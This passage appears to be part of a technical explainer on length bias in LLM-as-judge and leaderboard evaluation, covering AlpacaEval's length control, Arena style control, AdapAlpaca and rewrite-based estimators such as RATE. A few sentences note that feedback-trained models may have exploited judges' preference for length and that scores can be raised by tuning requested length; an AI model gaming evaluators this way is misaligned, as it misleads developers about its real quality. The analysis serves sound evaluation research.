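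The protection is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model to follow instructions about length, then varied the requested length. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and the highest score was similar to that of Mistral Medium, a commercial model. Someone could therefore raise a model's score by searching for the best length to request. Part of the gain might come from better answers, since a very short limit forces a model to leave things out.

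Human voters also favor longer responses, which weakens the other defense of the metric, that it agrees with those voters. In 2023 data for the first version of AlpacaEval, crowd workers preferred the longer response 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters, compared with 68% for the recommended GPT-4 judge. A rule that always picks the longest response agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, while a single human annotator agreed with the others 65.7% of the time.

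On the log-odds scale, the judge's preference for length was 0.75 and the humans' was 0.58. If the human preference is the standard, only about a quarter of the judge's preference was spurious, yet a length-controlled metric is designed to remove the judge's whole preference. AlpacaEval's documentation suggests that the human preference may come from flawed annotation by the crowd workers. That would justify removing more of the effect, but it would also make votes like these a poor test of whether a metric has removed the right amount. Chatbot Arena's votes come from different people, but Dubois and colleagues accept that those voters may also focus on surface features.

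Removing length can improve agreement with voters who like length, perhaps because some developers had tuned their models to a preference for length that was stronger in the judge than in the voters. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with human or AI feedback, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with such models having exploited the bias. Removing the whole effect may then be better than removing none, but this doesn't show that it is better than removing half. Length is also a much weaker guide to rankings of models than to individual votes. In the 2023 data, ranking nine models by how often they wrote the longer response gave a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking.

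Later evidence for the agreement is mixed. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared benchmarks with a style-adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking. Over 23 models, the correlation with this ranking was 0.746 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.761 for the raw one. When they averaged each win rate with IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model has followed instructions, the correlations were 0.925 for the length-controlled version and 0.891 for the raw one. One might have expected length control to have a clear advantage in both comparisons, since the human ranking was adjusted for style.

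A high correlation across very different models also doesn't guarantee that the benchmark can rank close variants of one model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their training settings. Three other chat evaluations ranked them similarly, but AlpacaEval 2.0's ranking correlated negatively with all three. The length correction may not be the cause, but many researchers use the benchmark for this kind of comparison.

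### How researchers use it in 2025 and 2026

The metric is still common in research on training language models, often with a different judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) replaces GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 to make the evaluation more reliable and cut its cost by about 90%. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 of the 805 instructions. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports the length-controlled win rate because it "correlates best with Chatbot Arena", citing the 2024 result.

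*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which uses GPT-4o as the judge, warns that the correlation of 0.98 applies only to the default judge and baseline. The paper also notes that the standard error AlpacaEval reports for the length-controlled rate, at most 0.26 points in its experiments, describes how well the regression fits, not the sampling error. The raw win rates had standard errors of up to 1.9 points, so a reader who relied on the smaller standard error could mistake a one-point difference for a real improvement.

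Many papers treat the metric as a measure of quality with length removed. *SP^2DPO* (2026) says that the regression separates "quality effects from length effects". *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) takes a higher length-controlled win rate as evidence that its improvement "is not driven by verbosity". This inference is reasonable if the competing explanation is that the model just writes more. But losing an advantage after the correction does not show that verbosity caused it, because the advantage may have come from content.

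Other papers interpret the gap between the two win rates, the length-controlled rate minus the raw rate. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a new training method with DPO, a standard method that trains directly on preference pairs, under 16 combinations of settings. The gap was larger with the new method in 14 of them, which the paper calls "the most direct evidence" of reduced length exploitation. However, the gap depends mainly on response length. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists both rates and the average length for ten training methods applied to the same Llama model. Across these methods, the rank correlation between average length and the gap is −0.88. The method with the shortest responses gained 6.3 points from the correction, and the one with the longest lost 2.3. A model that left out useful content would also write shorter responses and show a larger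 gap.

Researchers have also applied the method to other tasks. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) regresses a judge's scores on the model and method that produced each text and on the text's length, then sets the length term to zero. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how much individual features of a response change its chance of winning, with length held constant. If the feature is giving examples, this measures the value of examples that add no words. That value is lower than the value of the examples people actually write whenever the added length is itself worth something to the reader.

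The metric may be better suited to translation. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) found that the length-controlled and raw win rates agreed within one or two points. The source text determines what a translation should say, so a translator with extra room has little reason to add content, and Graph A's problem mostly disappears. Graph B's problem remains, because a complete translation is usually longer than one that leaves out a sentence.

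A conclusion is most convincing when it holds both with and without the length correction. *Pinned and Still Unstable* examined a surprising result in which judges preferred a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters to one with 235 billion. The smaller model wrote longer responses, so a bias toward length could have explained its lead. But it led with all three judges on the raw win rate, after a regression adjustment, and on the prompts where each model's response was within 25% of the baseline's length.

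## Style control and length matching on leaderboards

Human voters also favor longer answers, so leaderboards built on votes have the same problem as AlpacaEval. Some leaderboards correct for it with a similar regression. An alternative is to compare each answer with one of about the same length.

### Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena (now Arena), then run by the research group LMSYS, started using such a regression in August 2024. The LMSYS post *Does style matter?* calls the method style control.

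The ordinary leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry regression. Each vote is a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. The regression finds the model strengths, θ, that best predict which side won. Style control adds four features of the answers:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The first feature, z₁, compares the answers' lengths in tokens. The others compare their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for formatting. Each feature starts as

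(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count),

and LMSYS then rescales it so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The leaderboard ranks models by θ alone, which amounts to predicting votes between answers of equal length and formatting.

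LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and got these weights:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has more than three times the weight of the formatting features combined. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The weight on length could be too high in the same way, because the regression does not include a measure of content.

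With all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. The changes were often larger on hard prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

LMSYS calls length a confounder, though it is a mediator here too, and adds that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational and that length and quality may share causes. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The weight on length then includes some credit for the explanation, which is the same bias AlpacaEval's regression has in Graph B. LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting to address this.

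### One length weight for all models

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model, while Arena uses one weight for all models. The shared weight helps with models that always write more than their opponents, because the regression can learn it from other models' answers. It also preserves some of the difference between content and padding.

Suppose two models each write 100 more tokens than a baseline model. One fills them with content, which adds 0.30 to its log-odds, and the other only pads. The shortcut adds 0.20 to the log-odds of both. If length is measured in tokens and the two models influence the estimate equally, the shared weight is about 0.35 per 100 tokens.

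| Extra 100 tokens | Raw log-odds | Deserved | Separate weights | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Padding | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

The shared weight correctly keeps the two models 0.30 apart but puts both 0.15 too low relative to the shorter baseline. Style control is therefore more reliable for comparing models that write at similar lengths.

### Sentiment control and the current leaderboard

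In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the second result reflects requests such as "Roast me". Those users asked for harshness, so it should count in the answer's favor. A single weight for very negative responses cannot separate a good roast from a rude reply to an ordinary question. This analysis is also observational, and positive tone may correlate with better answers.

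Arena's *FAQ* still lists style control as part of the ranking method in 2026, and Arena publishes rankings with and without it for text, vision, search and documents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search. This implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. LMArena (2025) reports that the style weights for chat were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

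In May 2026, Arena also began correcting for a tendency in one new source of votes to favor the answer on the left. Removing all of that effect is easy to justify, because an answer's position on the screen cannot make it better. It is harder to justify removing the whole effect of length, since extra length can improve an answer.

### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

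The regression adjusts for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. It also adjusts for which model the user was already talking to. Each control affected different models:

- Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.
- Adjusting for Markdown moved o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th.
- Adjusting for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th.

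With all three controls, GPT-5 Chat moved from 2nd to 1st.

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that unobserved confounders could also explain the result. Extended thinking is one candidate, since Claude models that used it responded more slowly and did better on difficult prompts than the versions without it. If thinking makes an answer both slower and better, adjusting for loading time removes credit for the improvement.

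### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues examined why length affects win rates in the first place. They treat the quality of a response as the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the evaluator will accept the response, given its correctness, consistency, toxicity and so on. They define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as its conditional entropy given the instruction. They calculate this with von Neumann's entropy formula, following earlier work that applied it to language models' internal representations of text. Roughly, varied text has higher entropy than repetitive text.

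Entropy does not depend on whether information is relevant or true, so it is not the same as content. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers full of trivial and unrelated details. These answers had similar entropy to its ordinary answers but won far less than half of the comparisons against them. Biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers also lost, while prompting the model to be relevant and logical raised the win rate.

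The most informative test of whether judges reward length itself tripled each answer's length by repeating its text, which added no information. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original more often than the repeated version. Llama 3 8B gave the repeated answers a much higher win rate, so the effect depends on the judge. Repetition is unusually easy to notice, so GPT-4 Turbo might still reward padding that is better disguised.

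Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions within five length ranges and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
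| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly by adding information. The table is consistent with this, but length and entropy rise together in it, so it cannot show which one the judge rewarded. The repetition test is better evidence because it changed only length.

The fall in the raw win rate above 800 words also fits the theory poorly. Hu and colleagues attribute it to lower desirability, such as reduced consistency, but that means desirability depends on length after all. A causal graph that adds a negative path from length to score would fit the results better.

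### Matching answers by length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that uses these five sets of answers as references. If a model writes a 500-word answer, the judge compares it with GPT-4 Turbo's answer from the 400–600 word range. This method needs no regression, so the result does not depend on an assumed formula for the effect of length.

To test it, 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models compared the same answers that the judge did. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers under three prompts. One of them, called "Quality Enhancement", asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

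| Prompt | Ordinary reference: humans | Ordinary reference: judge | Matched reference: humans | Matched reference: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge came within about one percentage point of the humans. Hu and colleagues contrast this with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which was 24.4 points above the human figure for concise answers, but that figure comes from votes on answers of unequal length, which the length-controlled rate is not meant to predict. Its errors against the human votes on matched answers are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points for the three prompts, which are still larger than AdapAlpaca's.

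The results also cast doubt on how much bias there was to correct. With ordinary references, detailed answers did 50.8 points better than concise ones among humans and 49.9 points better with the judge, so by the human standard the judge had no excess preference for detailed answers. Matching reduced both gaps to about 27 points. If length affects preferences mainly through information, as Hu and colleagues conclude, much of the preference that matching removed was valid.

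The two models that each wrote 200 extra tokens in the AlpacaEval example show how this happens. The one that added content scores 1.0, and the one that added padding scores 0.4. Suppose a reference of the same length contains as much content as the first model's answer, so it also scores 1.0.

| Extra 200 tokens | Score minus matched reference's | Win rate with matching | Win rate for content alone |
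|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 | 50% | 64.6% |
| Padding | −0.6 | 35.4% | 50% |

Matching separates content from padding, whereas AlpacaEval's regression gives both models 50%. But matching gives the first model no credit for including more content than the baseline, because the opponent's response now contains more too. It measures how good a model's responses are for their length, but not whether that length was appropriate.

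Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which made their answers about 80 words longer. At 7 billion parameters, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on AdapAlpaca, which matches answers by length. At 70 billion, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. They conclude that length amplified the gain from DPO. On the log-odds scale, length matching reduced the gain by roughly 47% for the 7-billion model and 33% for the 70-billion one. Some of that difference may be undeserved, but some may reflect useful information in the extra words.

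Matching is also approximate. References in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 30-word answer is usually compared with a much longer one. The reference's quality can change with its length, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's longest answers did worse than those in the next range down, so a model that writes 900 words may be compared with a weaker reference than a model that writes 700.

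### What each metric removes

None of these metrics measures content, so none can remove the shortcut while keeping the credit for content that extra length makes room for.

| Metric | Held fixed | Routes removed | Routes that remain | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | Nothing | None | All, including the shortcut | Either graph, if the whole preference for length is deserved |
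| AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | Length equal to the baseline's | M → L → S; in Graph A, also M → L → C → S | Content that does not depend on length; style | Graph B, though omitting content biases the estimate |
| Arena style control | Equal length and formatting, with shared weights | The same routes, plus those through formatting | Other content; tone | Graph B, with the same bias, if formatting deserves no credit |
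| Arena sentiment control | The same, plus emojis and tone | The same routes, plus those through emojis and tone | Other content; remaining style | Graph B, with the same bias, if users have not asked for a particular tone |
| SEAL Showdown | Equal length, formatting and loading time | Routes through all three | Other content; tone | Graph B, with the same bias, if slower answers are not better because of extra thinking |
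| AdapAlpaca | The reference's length, within 200 words of the answer's | Most of the shortcut, and the content that GPT-4 Turbo would add at that length | Content above or below that level; style | Graph A, if the aim is to judge how well a model uses a given length |

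## Rewriting responses to change one route at a time

Length-controlled metrics use whatever responses the models happened to write, so they can't separate content from padding. An experimenter can separate them with counterfactual edits, which are rewrites meant to change one attribute of a response and leave the rest as it was. Padding a short answer and compressing a long one are enough to measure both routes from length to score.

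### Four versions of one answer

For an instruction such as "How should I keep fresh basil?", the experimenter collects a short answer and a long one, then pads the short answer to the long one's original length and compresses the long answer to the short one's original length.

| Version | Text | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, thin | You can keep fresh basil with its stems in a glass of water. | 13 | 0 |
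| Short, full (compressed) | Stems in a glass of water, changed daily. Never refrigerate: cold blackens leaves. | 13 | 0.30 |
| Long, thin (padded) | If you have fresh basil that you would like to keep, then one thing you can do is to keep it with its stems in a glass of water. | 29 | 0.20 |
| Long, full | Keep fresh basil with its stems in a glass of water, and change the water every day. Don't put it in the fridge, because cold turns the leaves black. | 29 | 0.55 |

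The texts differ by 16 words instead of 100 tokens so that they fit in a table. Suppose an evaluator still gives them the four scores of the running example. The padded text then gives the padding-first split (0.20 for length and 0.35 for content), and the compressed text gives the content-first split (0.30 for content and 0.25 for length). With all four scores, the experimenter can also calculate the interaction, 0.05.

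Each split needs only three of the texts, so an experimenter who can pad answers but not compress them can still report the padding-first split, though not the interaction.

The padded text makes a cross-world quantity observable, since anyone can write it and run the evaluator on it. The design doesn't need cross-world independence, because the experimenter changes the length of a particular answer while keeping its content, instead of averaging over separate groups. It also doesn't need a numerical measure of content, as long as the two texts convey the same points.

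These advantages depend on the edits being possible. A recipe with twelve ingredients will not fit into 13 words, so S(0, C(1)) has no value for that pair of lengths. Someone could pad "Canberra" to 500 words without adding a fact, but nobody would naturally write that, so the evaluator's score might reflect how strange the text is. Using a smaller difference in length helps. Dropping instructions whose responses are hard to edit this way also works, but the result then applies only to the instructions that remain.

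Even the compressed basil answer is clipped, and its "Never" is stronger than "Don't". If the evaluator takes off 0.10 for the clipped style, the compressed text scores 0.20 instead of 0.30. The content-first shortcut then appears to be 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the interaction appears to be 0.15 instead of 0.05.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

The clipped style is an off-target change, meaning that the rewrite unintentionally altered another attribute. Experiments with thousands of responses usually rely on a language model to do the editing, and language models make many such changes. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to deal with this problem.

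A simple way to measure how a binary attribute, such as being long or short, affects scores is to have a model rewrite each response to the opposite value and compare the rewrite's score with the original's. This comparison also includes the effects of everything else the rewriting model tends to change, because the original came from a different writer.

In one example, a film review begins with a vowel and is full of typos. A reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite therefore suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

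RATE makes this comparison for every response. Applied to length, it uses these differences:

- for a short response, score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened);
- for a long response, score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened).

Neither formula uses the original response's score. Averaging the differences over the short responses gives the effect of length for short responses, and likewise for the long ones. Averaging these two effects, weighted by group size, gives the overall effect. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

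The method assumes that off-target changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. It also assumes that the score is the sum of two parts, one depending on the target attribute and features that rewriting never alters, and the other on the remaining features, which rewriting may alter.

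Under these assumptions the errors cancel. Write A(long) and A(short) for the first part of the score, and let b be the average of the second part after a rewrite. RATE's average difference is

[A(long) + b] − [A(short) + b] = A(long) − A(short).

Under Reber and colleagues' theorem, the estimates are unbiased if scores are bounded and the responses are an independent sample that includes both long and short ones. The estimates' typical error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many responses halve it. These conditions are sufficient, and the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some circumstances.

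### The tests of RATE

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more of the words, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The test with the sentiment classifier used length as the attribute. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero, but it fell as long reviews became more likely to be positive, while RATE's estimate did not. A third test used helpfulness, which should have a real effect on a reward model. The effect estimated by simple comparison grew when helpful responses in the sample were also more complex, while the rewrite-based estimates stayed roughly constant.

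Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time. The simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE, and they concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models was a version of another, trained to remove several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, this training reduced the effect of length less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have led the model to penalize complexity.

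This is good evidence against measuring length bias with raw averages, but weaker evidence that RATE gives the right value for length. GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it rewrites, so the vowel test satisfied the first assumption. In the other test with a known answer, the classifier responded to sentiment, so facts that GPT-4o added or removed would hardly have changed its output. Neither test shows what happens when the evaluator rewards content and the editor changes it.

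### Shortening deletes and lengthening invents

An editor that shortens a text has to leave something out, and one that lengthens a text has to find something to add. These are different errors, so the first assumption is doubtful for length. Let a be the average effect on the score of the unintended changes made in lengthening, and b the average effect of those made in shortening. If each rewrite replaces the side effects of the one before, RATE gives

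estimate = true effect + (a − b).

Typo correction cancels because it contributes equally to a and b, but changes in content do not cancel. Suppose the true direct effect is 0.20, lengthening adds relevant detail worth 0.10, and shortening removes detail worth 0.05. Then a is 0.10, b is −0.05, and the estimate is 0.35. A larger sample would not remove this bias, and comparing the short and long responses would not reveal it, because both groups are biased by the same amount.

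A second rewrite can't recover content that the first one deleted. If the editor shortens a full answer to one point and then pads it back to its old length, RATE compares a short text and a long text that both make only that point. In the running example, the difference between them is 0.20, but the direct effect of length for the original full answer is 0.25. The interaction also violates the second assumption, because the value of the content depends on the length.

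Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a forum for simple explanations, with the reward for each version. The original answers score between 0.08 and 0.14. The single-rewrite comparison favors the longer text in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. RATE's comparison, which uses a second rewrite, favors it in five cases, by 0.002 on average over all eight. Most of the apparent effect of length in these few examples came from GPT-4o having rewritten the text at all.

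In another of their examples, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, the estimated effect of length changes sign. The original has about 70 words and a reward of 0.113. The longer version has about 117 words and a reward of 0.127, and the version shortened again has 56 words and a reward of 0.138. The estimated effect of length is +0.013 with the single rewrite and −0.011 with RATE. Lengthening also fixed an ungrammatical sentence, which may explain part of the gain from the single rewrite. Shortening then took the text well below its original length, so the single-rewrite estimate covers a change of about 46 words, while the RATE estimate covers about 61.

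*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that edits in opposite directions can have different effects. The study trained a model to name the behaviors that a reward model prefers, then checked each proposed behavior by adding it to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With the best explainer for one reward model, adding the behavior raised the reward in 65.3% of cases and removing it lowered the reward in 58.6%, but both happened in only 48.4%. About 27% of the behaviors therefore passed in one direction and failed in the other. The editor may have caused this mismatch, but the two edits also started from different responses, and a behavior may matter more in one than in the other.

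Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, describe an ideal editor as one that sets the shortcut feature to the requested value, leaves the relevant content unchanged, and produces only the kinds of text the evaluated model was trained on. One of their methods also requires edits toward different values to be equally natural. They warn that one value may need only a small substitution while another needs a longer or less fluent rewrite. Their check is whether a language model consistently assigns higher probability to the edits toward one value. This check would need to adjust for length, since extra tokens nearly always lower a text's probability.

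### What the editing instruction measures

GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". This doesn't specify whether to lengthen an answer by padding it, which would measure the direct effect of length, or by adding points, which would measure something closer to the total effect. The table shows what different instructions would measure with the basil answers.

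| Starting text | Instruction to the editor | Change in score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, thin | Restate the same point in 29 words | +0.20 | Shortcut, padding first |
| Long, full | Keep every point but use 13 words | −0.25 | Shortcut, content first, with the sign reversed |
| Short, thin | Add the missing points but stay at 13 words | +0.30 | Content alone |
| Short, thin | Write the answer you would give in 29 words | +0.55 | Total effect |
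| Short, thin | Make it longer and change nothing else | 0.20 to 0.55 | Depends on what the editor adds |

This ambiguity affects how to read RATE's results for reward models. If GPT-4o mostly padded, a small estimate means that the direct effect is small, but a reward model could still give longer answers much higher scores for their content. The simple comparison of averages includes this credit for content as well as any confounding, so the gap between that comparison and RATE's estimate may not be entirely due to confounding.

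*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a more precise instruction. GPT-4o is asked to make a text about 50% longer without adding new facts, arguments or conclusions, using only redundant phrasing, examples that restate existing points, and elaborations of claims already made. This targets the direct effect, although an example that restates a point can still make the point easier to understand, which a designer may want to reward. The experiment pads only the worse of two answers, so it measures whether padding helps that answer win, but not whether padding affects better answers in the same way.

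### Checking whether an edit changed only one thing

Some errors are easy to find by looking at the texts. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an experiment in Turkish and English in which a limit on output length, meant for the judge, also applied to the model writing the false answers. The limit cut one model's answers to a few words, and these broken texts produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. Counting the words in every edited response would catch this kind of failure.

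Other off-target changes are harder to spot. In one widely used set of edits, GPT-4 revises answers to 142 questions by adding rich formatting or references. *VoirDire* (2026), which reuses these edits, notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. A judge that prefers the formatted version may therefore be responding to its length or wording.

Two controls help measure how much the editing process itself affects the score. An identity control scores the same text twice, or has a judge compare a text with an exact copy. Any difference comes from random variation or from the order of the answers. In a neutral rewrite, the editor rewords a response without changing its length or content. If the neutral rewrite scores 0.08 above the original and the padded rewrite scores 0.28 above it, the padding adds about 0.20. Like RATE's second rewrite, this comparison removes the effect of changes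 the editor makes every time, but not of those it makes only when lengthening.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes such a control in detail for scientific claims. An editor makes exactly one change to the surface form of a sentence and must keep the length within a set percentage of the original. A separate model then answers five questions about each original and its edit, including whether the facts are identical and whether the claim has become broader or narrower. Separate questions are useful because a sentence can keep all its numbers while its claim becomes broader.

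These filters depend on a model detecting when the meaning has changed. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tests how well models do this. Each of 80 passages had one planted change to what it claimed, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each altered passage still meant the same as the original. In the first condition, the planted change was the only one. In the second, Gemma had also reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. The third used the same rewrites, with instructions to check each claim, qualification, frequency and so on. The judges should have rejected every altered passage, and the table shows how often they did not.

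| Checking model | Planted change alone | Inside a rewrite | Inside a rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

On passages with a valid verdict in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised the error rate by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Sometimes a checker approved a passage even though its response mentioned the change. DeepSeek, for example, accepted a passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". This is a problem for padding and compression because both reword most of a text, and the checkers did worst when the surrounding text was reworded.

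The checklist is an easy improvement, but the test doesn't show how many good edits it would reject. The acceptable texts differed from the original only in having a heading, so they were easy to approve, yet GLM still rejected 8 of 77 with the checklist. Kaliutau also reviewed 24 of the rewrites and found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them, although the editor had been told to keep every proposition. Those rewrites had a median length of 99.1% of the original, so the experiment doesn't show whether lengthening or shortening causes more of these changes.

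Undetected changes bias the result even when they are uncommon. Suppose a fifth of the padded texts that pass the filter convey everything in the long answer. If those texts score 0.55 and the rest score 0.20, the average is 0.27, and the shortcut appears about a third larger than it is. A stricter filter reduces this error but also changes which responses are in the sample. If simple answers are easier to pad cleanly, the remaining pairs will mostly contain simple answers. Experimenters should therefore report how many edits failed and for which instructions.

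Rewrites of code can be checked more reliably. The code audit in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) changes only comments and docstrings, the explanatory notes that a computer ignores when it runs a program, and uses unit tests to determine whether the code is correct. The edits can't affect correctness, so no model has to judge whether they did. But comments can help a human reader, so the edits hold content fixed only if the designer cares solely about whether the code works. The results also depended on the wording of the edits. On three new edit templates, the same statistical correction reduced the effect of formatting in one, overcorrected in another and increased the effect in the third. An experiment that pads every response in the same style may have a similar problem.

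### False interactions from the rating scale

The four-text design measures whether length and content interact, but a judge's scoring scale can create or hide an interaction. For example, a judge's underlying score might be the sum of a length effect and a content effect, while the judge reports only whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Underlying marks (short thin, padded, compressed, long full) | Reported marks | Apparent interaction |
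|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.4, 7.4, 7.8 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | +1 |
| 7.4, 7.8, 7.8, 8.2 | 7, 8, 8, 8 | −1 |
| 9, 10, 10, 11 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | −1 |

None of the three rows has a real interaction. In the first two, padding and content are each worth 0.4, and rounding produces interactions with opposite signs because the starting marks differ. These errors cancel over many responses if the underlying marks are spread evenly between whole numbers. The error in the third row doesn't cancel, because it comes from capping marks at 10. If most of the long, full answers have underlying marks above 10, padding will appear to be worth less in a full answer than in a thin one.

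Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found the same problem in audits of how language models treat people with different combinations of identities, such as caste and religion. They built 150 datasets with no interactions and tested 738 combinations in each. With continuous answers, their method reported an average of 0.09 false interactions per dataset. When they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, it reported at least one false interaction in 20% of the datasets, although they had designed it to do so in 5%. Three existing methods did so in at least 73%.

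They also criticize the common shortcut in such audits of reporting an interaction whenever a combination has a larger effect than either of its parts. An interaction is a departure from the sum of the separate effects, and two effects that simply add up will often meet the shortcut's condition. In the version of the running example without an interaction, the long, full answer scores 0.50, which is larger than the padded answer's 0.20 or the compressed answer's 0.30 but equal to their sum.

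An experimenter can test for a ceiling by looking at responses with lower marks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, an audit from August 2026, did this for the effect of prior scores on a judge's marks out of 5. Marks that started closer to 5 fell by more, as expected if there is a ceiling. But marks away from the ceiling also fell, by 0.23 on average, so the audit concludes that the ceiling cannot be the whole explanation. The larger falls near 5 are weak evidence for a ceiling anyway, because a starting mark that is too high by chance will be close to 5 and will also tend to fall the next time.

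*Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) takes another approach, comparing the share of responses rated at or below each mark. With the basil design, an experimenter would calculate, for example, how often each of the four versions gets a 7 or lower. The result doesn't depend on whether the gap between 7 and 8 means as much as the gap between 9 and 10. The comparison still can't distinguish two answers that both receive a 10, so the experimenter needs instructions on which even the best version scores below 10.

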